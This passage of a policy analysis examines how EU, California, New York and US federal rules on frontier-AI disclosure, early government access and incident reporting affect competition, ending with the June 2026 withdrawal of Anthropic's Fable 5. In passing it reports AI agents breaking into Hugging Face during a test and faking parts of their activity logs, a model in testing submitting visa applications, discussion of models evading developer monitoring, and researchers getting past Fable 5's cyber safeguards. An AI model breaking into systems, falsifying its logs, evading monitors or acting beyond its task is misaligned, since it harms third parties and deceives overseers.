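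Critics of EU regulation also warn that companies will launch later in Europe or not at all, and some have. Apple said in June 2024 it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. A month later Meta said it wouldn't release its next model for text and images there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both announcements came more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They show that large companies will withhold products from Europe, but they are weak evidence against a notification duty that doesn't require companies to wait before releasing a model.

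In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. The AI Office and its outside evaluators then struggled to get access to it. In May, OpenAI was reportedly offering the Commission access to its new cybersecurity model, and LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

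The Commission couldn't yet compel access in May, so OpenAI's offer was voluntary. The offer suggests that early disclosure can be a selling point, because a company that cooperates looks to governments like a safer supplier. There is no public evidence that OpenAI won contracts this way.

The French developer Mistral has the same legal duties as its American competitors and signed the same Code. Its position differs mainly because Europe is its home market. An American company that finds the Act troublesome can launch in the United States first and earn revenue there while it prepares for Europe. Mistral could also launch abroad first, but it would be turning away its nearest customers.

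Mistral could also gain from the Act if the Commission restricted an American model and customers needed a replacement. Three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that full enforcement would benefit European companies. The signatories also warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Without those checks, a developer that understated its computing power or test results could save money at the expense of honest competitors, including European ones. The Commission hasn't restricted OpenAI's or Anthropic's models over the summer's incidents, so those incidents haven't given Mistral an opportunity to replace them.

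## California and New York: public reports and confidential filings

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding, but like the EU's AI Act they let developers release a model without official permission. Under both laws, a developer publishes some facts, which competitors can read, and sends others only to the state. The confidential filings include summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

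### What developers publish in California

SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers above the 10^26 training threshold whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that figure, so a large technology company can't avoid these duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold gives only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes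 over $1 billion in damage. Many developers already publish a model card, a technical document about the model, at launch. A card that contains the required facts satisfies the law, so these developers should have little extra paperwork.

Competitors usually learn nothing from this report before launch day, though limited previews may be an exception. The law treats a model as released once a third party can use it, unless that party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. A developer that let five banks preview a model for their own work would therefore seem required to publish the report at that point, possibly weeks before general release.

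Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and manage internal use. They must review it every year and publish the new version, with their reasons, within 30 days of any material change.

The developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a specific promise is easier to break. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban should make a little-known developer's safety claims more credible to customers.

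A developer can remove trade secrets from anything it publishes under the law, as well as details that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It doesn't need approval, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the full version for five years.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, so a competitor can't use the law to challenge a rival's disclosures. For a developer with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum EU fine is about 2,000 times as large. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

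### What goes only to the state, and how New York differs

In California, large developers send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". They file through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, rather than by email, the method the federal government proposed in 2024.

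SB 53 most clearly requires disclosure before release in its provision on internal-use summaries. A developer that starts using a new model internally in January and assesses its risks in February might send the state a summary in March, even if it doesn't release the model to customers until June. But if it releases the model in February, officials will learn about it at the same time as the public.

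An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments. Late amendments made the assessments confidential and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Confidentiality protects developers' plans from competitors, but it also prevents customers and researchers from checking what developers tell the state.

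New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's text, including the redaction rules. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarises its penalties. The main differences are:

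| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles each risk |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as the state agrees |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
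| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |

New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If the office split its costs equally rather than by revenue, a developer just above the revenue threshold would pay as much as Google. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements, so developers can't be sure their duties will stay the same.

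Both states exempt confidential filings from public-records requests, but their rules for sharing them within government differ. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and other state agencies, but the provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's office may share both kinds of filing with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that states should share more, because the federal government is better able to act on threats to national security. Wider sharing would make the information more useful, but it would also increase the risk of leaks.

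A developer that operates nationally has to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In 2026, Illinois became the first of the three to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Similar definitions in the state laws reduce duplication. California and New York can also accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Some bills now in Congress would keep state laws in force.

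### California's first year

Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how little California's law required developers to report. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, but the state's emergency office concluded that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local found. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, which the law didn't require them to report either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

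SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought that the Hugging Face attack might count as deception outside such a test, but that the increase in risk would be the hardest condition to show. They wrote in July, before investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk materially increased.

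The law also gives developers some reason not to look for problems. A developer must send the state a summary of "any" assessment of internal use, so one that does fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for these assessments. California's law already partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to have a framework that covers the risks of internal use, and to follow it. But the state would have to find out that a developer had skipped an assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do this and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

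At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". From 1 January 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed, which may make compliance slightly clearer. The law doesn't require a similar report on internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many developers sent them.

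The most thorough study of the law so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November. It describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims. It argues that the state's early decisions will matter for years, particularly those about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the state hears about serious incidents. The study is sympathetic to the law. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues that proposed the approach, and one contributor has since joined the emergency office.

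After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test their models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-controls company AI Squared, as saying that such rules could protect incumbents if they eventually applied to smaller developers. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it told the governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

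Kimura's company would probably gain from tougher rules, so his warning isn't obviously self-serving. He also accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays", which gives it a commercial reason to want competitors to face the same requirements. But companies with revenue below $500 million would avoid the cost unless lawmakers also lowered the threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Kimura identifies a developer that SB 53 has kept out of the market.

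### What internal use would reveal to a competitor

SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments from internal use but doesn't specify which facts belong in it. Charnock and colleagues propose a list, and its most commercially sensitive items are:

| Fact | What officials could learn | What a competitor could learn | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an internal model is a variant of a public one | What safety training it probably had | That a new training run has begun | Regulators and auditors first, the public after a short delay |
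| How much of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones | How quickly AI is taking over research | The developer's research priorities | The public gets general or relative figures, regulators get details |
| What staff use the models for | Where an error could do most damage | A new use or workflow worth copying | The public gets a general description, trusted outsiders get details |
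| How long models work without supervision, and how much of their work people check | How far an error could spread | How much of its work the developer has automated | The public gets a summary, trusted outsiders get details |

The paper also proposes that developers report scores on a few tests of research and coding ability after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It mainly discusses the burden of producing these scores, but a competitor could also use them to estimate the developer's lead. The scores would be most sensitive for a model the developer had not yet announced.

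Details of safeguards are also sensitive because attackers could use them, as could a model trying to avoid its developer's monitoring. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic would want to fix such weaknesses before anyone published them. But a competitor that used similar monitoring could learn from a confidential warning without receiving commercial secrets.

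Developers already publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic reported that staff using Mythos Preview became four times as productive on average. A competitor could learn from this that internal use was worth expanding, but not how Anthropic achieved the gain.

Even if confidential filing keeps a developer's practices from competitors, an official may object to how much freedom the developer's staff give a model. The developer therefore has a reason to describe its practices in the mildest accurate terms, and a regulator that can't inspect the systems will struggle to tell whether the developer has done so.

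### How publication can change prices

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-period mathematical model, revised in November 2026, to study what happens when a developer has to publish information that also helps a competitor. In the first period, an established developer sets a fee for using its AI model and chooses how open to be. A customer then adapts the AI model and sells the result to users. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing AI model, and the customer decides whether to switch.

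Openness here means publishing tools, documentation or model weights that make adaptation cheaper. It attracts the customer in the first period, but the customer can reuse some of the published material with the competitor's AI model later. Experience works the other way. The more the customer uses the established developer's AI model, the better it learns to adapt that model, and in the basic version of the theory this knowledge is useless with any other. The developer's best strategy depends on how quickly the customer learns:

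| The customer's learning | Fee in the first period | Openness | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Full | Customer switches |
| Stronger | High | Restricted | Customer stays |
| Very strong | Low | Higher, but still partial | Customer stays |

A legal requirement to publish everything can remove the developer's reason to charge a low fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that a low fee earns the developer $60 million in the first period and $80 million in the second, because the customer stays. A high fee earns $100 million in the first period, but the customer then leaves. The low fee is better because it earns $140 million in total. If the law requires developers to publish everything, the competitor's AI model becomes so cheap to adopt that the customer leaves in either case. The low fee then earns only $60 million, so the developer charges the high fee.

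The customer now pays more in the first period and may invest less in adapting the AI model, even though the published material makes adaptation easier. In the second period, the customer benefits because it can adapt the competitor's AI model at lower cost. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the first-period loss exceeds the second-period gain, counting developers, the customer and users together. A rule can therefore help a new competitor win customers and still leave these groups worse off overall. For example, if the first-period loss is $30 million, they end up $10 million worse off with a second-period gain of $20 million, but $10 million better off with a gain of $40 million.

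The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other AI models, because the developer then can't as easily keep the customer with a low fee. This seems realistic for some products, such as the coding tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers and so requires its maker to know how to work with more than one.

SB 53 is unlikely to cause an openness trap. It requires safety summaries, which do little to reduce the cost of adapting a competitor's model, and it lets developers leave out trade secrets. A law that forced developers to release weights or detailed technical tools would be much closer to what Xu and colleagues study. Their analysis also assumes that the basic quality of models stays fixed, but customers often switch because a better model comes out.

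### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

Competitors may also respond to disclosure by spending less on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) explores this with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain if it wins, and 1, which removes the risk. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

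Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. The risk of disaster is highest when the race is close. At full hostility (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.7 accepts a 30% risk, and one with an advantage of 0.1 accepts a 90% risk.

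The paper's surprising conclusion is that more information generally increases the risk. For two teams, with every capability in the stated range equally likely, the equations give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hostility (*e* = 1), capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half hostility (*e* = 0.5), capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

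Real developers know a good deal about their own models, so a disclosure law would mainly move them from the third column, where each team knows only its own capability, to the fourth, where it also knows the other team's. That raises the risk in the first example and lowers it in the second, where teams care less about who wins. In the second example, a leader that learns the other team is well behind has less reason to cut safety, whereas a team that knows only its own capability cuts safety in case the race is close.

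Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine these opposing effects more generally in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their mathematical model, a team with a higher score is more likely to win but isn't certain to. They find that a race is usually safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead makes victory very likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume the most decisive race possible, in which the team with the highest score always wins.

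Having the best AI model is not very decisive in today's market, because several developers have large businesses and the one with the second-best model still makes sales. This suggests that publishing test results should do more good than harm. But developers may believe that the first company to automate AI research will gain a lasting lead. If so, the figures on internal computing that Charnock and colleagues discuss would be among the most dangerous to publish. They warn that a visible shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research.

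None of these mathematical models covers confidential disclosure to a regulator. They compare what developers or customers know, so they leave out the possibility that information leaks or that an official acts on a warning. They also assume that the disclosed facts are true, which is a strong assumption for California, where regulators have no routine way to check filings. In the two race models, competitors learn how far ahead a team is but not how it got there, so they can't copy its methods. Xu and colleagues let competitors benefit from published material but leave out safety.

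The models also don't use data from AI companies. New York's law, which starts in January 2027, will offer little chance to test them. Researchers could look for changes in prices, release dates or safety spending, but the law will cover nearly the same few large developers as California's, and these companies sell the same AI models across the country, so there will be hardly any others to compare them with.

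## The US early-access programme of 2026

California and New York mostly ask developers for documents, but under the programme that President Trump ordered in June 2026, the federal government asks for access to the model itself, up to 30 days before other selected organisations get it. The programme is formally voluntary, though a developer that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse. It also gives officials a say in which companies can use a powerful model before their competitors do.

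### From the 2024 agreements to the June order

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to give the Commerce Department pre-release access to their models in August 2024, when the department's testing body was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration revoked the compulsory reporting duty but kept the institute, renaming it CAISI in 2025. Google, Microsoft and xAI made their own voluntary agreements in May 2026. In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) wrote that month that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed.

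Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, seems to have changed officials' minds. Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reports in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that in April Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about security shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. The Treasury had played little part in AI policy until then, and its new role helps explain why a programme for testing AI models pays so much attention to banks.

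Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. According to Horizon, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version.

The signed order doesn't explain why the draft's 90 days became 30. Industry pressure is the most likely reason, since some companies had wanted 14 days and 30 looks like a compromise. Sacks may have helped, but the reporting links him to the order's delay, not to the number of days. A 90-day period would also have worked against the order's purpose, because hospitals and banks would have waited three months for a tool meant to protect them. If a frontier model leads its market for six months, as assumed earlier, 90 days would have used up half that lead.

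### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the programme. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, while CISA defends civilian networks.

Clause (a) creates the classified test. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a covered frontier model after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model with advanced biology skills but mediocre hacking skills falls outside the programme. The order has no revenue threshold, so even a start-up with 20 employees is covered if its model is good enough at hacking.

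According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the testing. The order requires consultation with CAISI's parent agency but gives it no other role, even though CAISI already had agreements with the main developers. The NSA has more expertise in hacking than almost any other part of the government. But its director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, so foreign customers might worry about what the NSA does with a model during its 30 days. A civilian tester would reduce that worry, which would help developers with many customers abroad commercially.

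Under clause (b), developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. Because the threshold is secret, they have to ask to be sure, and asking reveals that the model exists. The order sets no deadline for the answer.

A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else. If a developer gives officials access on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October and everyone else on 1 November, ordinary customers get the model two months after the government does. If the developer would have spent September testing the model anyway, the government's access causes almost no delay. The law firm Skadden advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days when they plan a release (*New AI Executive Order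 Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

This sequence could also affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested safeguards on unreleased American models. The order doesn't specify whether a foreign government's testers count as trusted partners. If they do, a developer that follows the order would let American agencies test a model first, and the institute might start up to 30 days later. The institute would then have less time to find a flaw before general release, unless the developer delayed the launch. If foreign testers don't count as trusted partners, the developer can give both governments access on the same day.

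The government's access is subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with safeguards against disloyal insiders and limits on how officials use the model. The order leaves the details open. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale expects careful negotiation over trade secrets, model weights and who receives access. The weights matter most because, if officials hold them, a thief who breaks into a government computer could get the whole model. If officials use the model through the developer's own servers instead, the thief may get some test results.

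Developers have less legal protection under this programme than they had under the 2023 reporting requirement, because the June order doesn't invoke the Defense Production Act and its secrecy rule. The order's final section also rules out any new right that a company could enforce against the government in court. The general law against leaking trade secrets still applies but, as in the Monsanto case, it may not be enough, so a developer would be safer with the protections written into a contract. OpenAI or Google can probably negotiate a better contract than a start-up can.

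Clause (b) also provides for developers and the government to choose the trusted partners together.

Clause (c) prevents officials from using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. WilmerHale correctly reads the order as giving the government no veto and leaving developers in control of when they release a model. But clause (c) limits only section 3, so officials can still use other laws, as they did later in June when they restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 through export controls. WilmerHale also expects that parts of the programme may be added to government purchasing standards and contracts. A developer that depends on federal sales would then have to take part or lose customers, while one that sells only to consumers could refuse more easily.

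### Why defenders want a head start

A model that finds security flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all.

Suppose a new model finds 300 serious flaws in a bank's systems, and the bank's staff can fix 15 each working day, so fixing them all takes four weeks. If criminals get the model at the same time as the bank, they can exploit some of the flaws for most of that period. Giving the bank access 30 days earlier would let its staff fix them all before criminals get the model.

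The argument is strongest for companies whose software many others use. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, every bank that installs the update benefits, including those without early access. A bank that fixes its own internal software protects only itself and its customers.

Another way to spread the benefit is the clearinghouse that Section 2 of the order directs the Treasury to set up with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute the fixes. A small bank could install a fix without using the model that found the flaw. This would give it much of the security benefit and leave fewer companies with a commercial head start. Under Section 2, officials should also help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models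 where appropriate. Few of these organisations have the staff to use such a model well, so the clearinghouse may help them more than direct access would.

Each additional partner also increases the risk that someone steals or misuses the model, so officials have a good security reason to keep the group small. But a smaller group gives its members a more valuable advantage over everyone else.

### What early access is worth

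Anthropic had tried this approach before the order. Under Project Glasswing, it limited Mythos to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations.

Those partners could look for flaws in their own systems before most of their competitors could. Anthropic probably benefited too, because its partners learned to work with its model while they had no equally good alternative to compare it with. In Xu and colleagues' mathematical model, a customer that has learned to adapt one developer's model is less likely to switch to another. There are no public figures on what the access was worth, so the best way to judge its value is to look at how each kind of partner makes money.

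A large bank gains only a little from using a model early in its ordinary business. If a bank has 10,000 programmers who cost $200,000 each a year, it spends $2 billion a year on them. If the new model makes them 5% more productive than the model its competitors use would, a month of exclusive access is worth about $8 million, which is too little to affect competition between banks that earn billions. Avoiding a serious break-in could be worth much more, but the programme exists to provide that benefit.

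A security firm has more to gain relative to its size, because finding flaws is its business. It can spend the month building a product on the new model and start selling it on the day of general release, when its competitors are just starting work. If its customers sign annual contracts spread evenly over the year, about a twelfth of them come up for renewal in any month. The firm with early access can offer those customers a product nobody else has, and a competitor that catches up a month later may have to wait a year to win them back.

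A cloud company that also sells AI would, with early access, see a competitor's product before launch. It could learn the new model's weaknesses and adjust its own prices and marketing. It could also train its own model on the new model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The White House considers distillation a threat and, in a companion memorandum to the order, directs the NSA to help developers defend against it, as Horizon explains. Yet cloud companies are also among the most useful security partners, because they host the software of thousands of other businesses.

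Excluding these trusted partners would therefore be a mistake, and it would be better to limit what they can do with the model. The developer could give access only to a cloud company's security team, ban any use for training or comparing models, and log every request. It could require a bank or security firm to use the model only for defence until general release. The developer would have to put these limits in its own contracts, because the order's protections cover the government's access and the clause on trusted partners doesn't repeat them.

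The choice of partners is also open to favouritism. A developer has reason to choose the customers that will spend the most and exclude its competitors. Officials may prefer companies they already know. The order directs developers and officials to collaborate but doesn't settle who decides if they disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. Horizon reports that technology and finance executives on the president's science council, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen, have influenced AI policy. Neither source shows that officials chose a trusted partner for the wrong reasons. Outsiders could check for favouritism if the government published its criteria and the list of partners.

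### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A White House official told reporters only that the tests were voluntary and that talks on the next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still hadn't released the framework in September.

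The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The group was concerned that secrecy could hide corruption, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

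A developer that did not see a preview of the framework has to plan a release without knowing when the programme starts, how long each stage lasts or what contract the government will offer. Suppose a start-up spends $5 million a month and doesn't know whether it can launch in October or December. It has to raise an extra $10 million in case it can't launch until December. A competitor that has read the framework can plan around the real schedule.

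Secrecy also hurts companies that want to be trusted partners. A regional security firm that wants early access doesn't know whom to ask or what standard it must meet, while a larger competitor may get an invitation. These harms follow from how the programme works, and there is no public evidence that any particular company has suffered them.

Officials have good reason to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a detailed list of what a model can break into would help attackers. But the government could publish the timetable, the way to apply and a standard contract without revealing any of this. Doing so would probably save it time too, as published criteria seem to have done for medical devices.

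Developers also have reason to ask who sees their test results. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). The centre is part of the Commerce Department, and the report raised concerns about its independence. If political staff can see confidential results, more people could leak them, and a developer that has quarrelled with the administration may be less willing to share a model. The government has also renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

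### The SI Force and the December deadline

The new name follows an order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now takes part through SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four promises:

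- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which news reports also call the White House's AI task force or Jay Clayton's task force. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. One of the three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) gave Ferguson as much prominence as Clayton.

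The SI Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science council for a report on AI risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The June order is still the legal basis for the early-access programme.

On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's promises. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

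None of these dates is legally binding. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump has called it morally binding. A company that misses the December deadline would break a public promise but face no penalty under the accord. Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that there is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and receive the first report a year later.

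The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a company that lied about having an auditor would run a greater legal risk than one that simply ignored the audit promise. Companies may also think it unwise to disappoint a task force that includes the FTC's chairman, which makes the promise harder to ignore in practice than it is in law.

Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board and don't have to report to the government, so hiring one isn't pre-release disclosure to a regulator. But an auditor does see commercial secrets, and the same auditor may work for several competitors, because six companies need auditors at once and few firms know how to test frontier models. Financial auditors deal with this through confidentiality rules and separate teams, and AI auditors would need similar arrangements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who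 will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain if the government required accreditation, but the question is fair because each company picks its own auditor.

The SI Force's plans for incident reports are closer to compulsory disclosure. Emil Michael, a defence official and another vice chair, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The October meeting that adopted the charter did not cover new laws or rules, but days earlier the SI Force's leaders had warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", without specifying the consequences. The task force took its first action after an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions*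 (2026). If companies have to report incidents like that one, the government will sometimes learn about a model well before the 30-day access period begins.

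## The Anthropic and OpenAI models held back in June 2026

In June 2026, before officials had worked out how the early-access programme would operate, the US government intervened in two model releases. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a binding export-control directive, and Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide until 1 July. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. OpenAI agreed, then released the model to everyone on 9 July. Both companies had shown officials their models before launch.

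### Fable 5's four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way to make it identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

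Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and its foreign employees.

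Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### What each side says

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the weakness narrow and said the government had given no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Those models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

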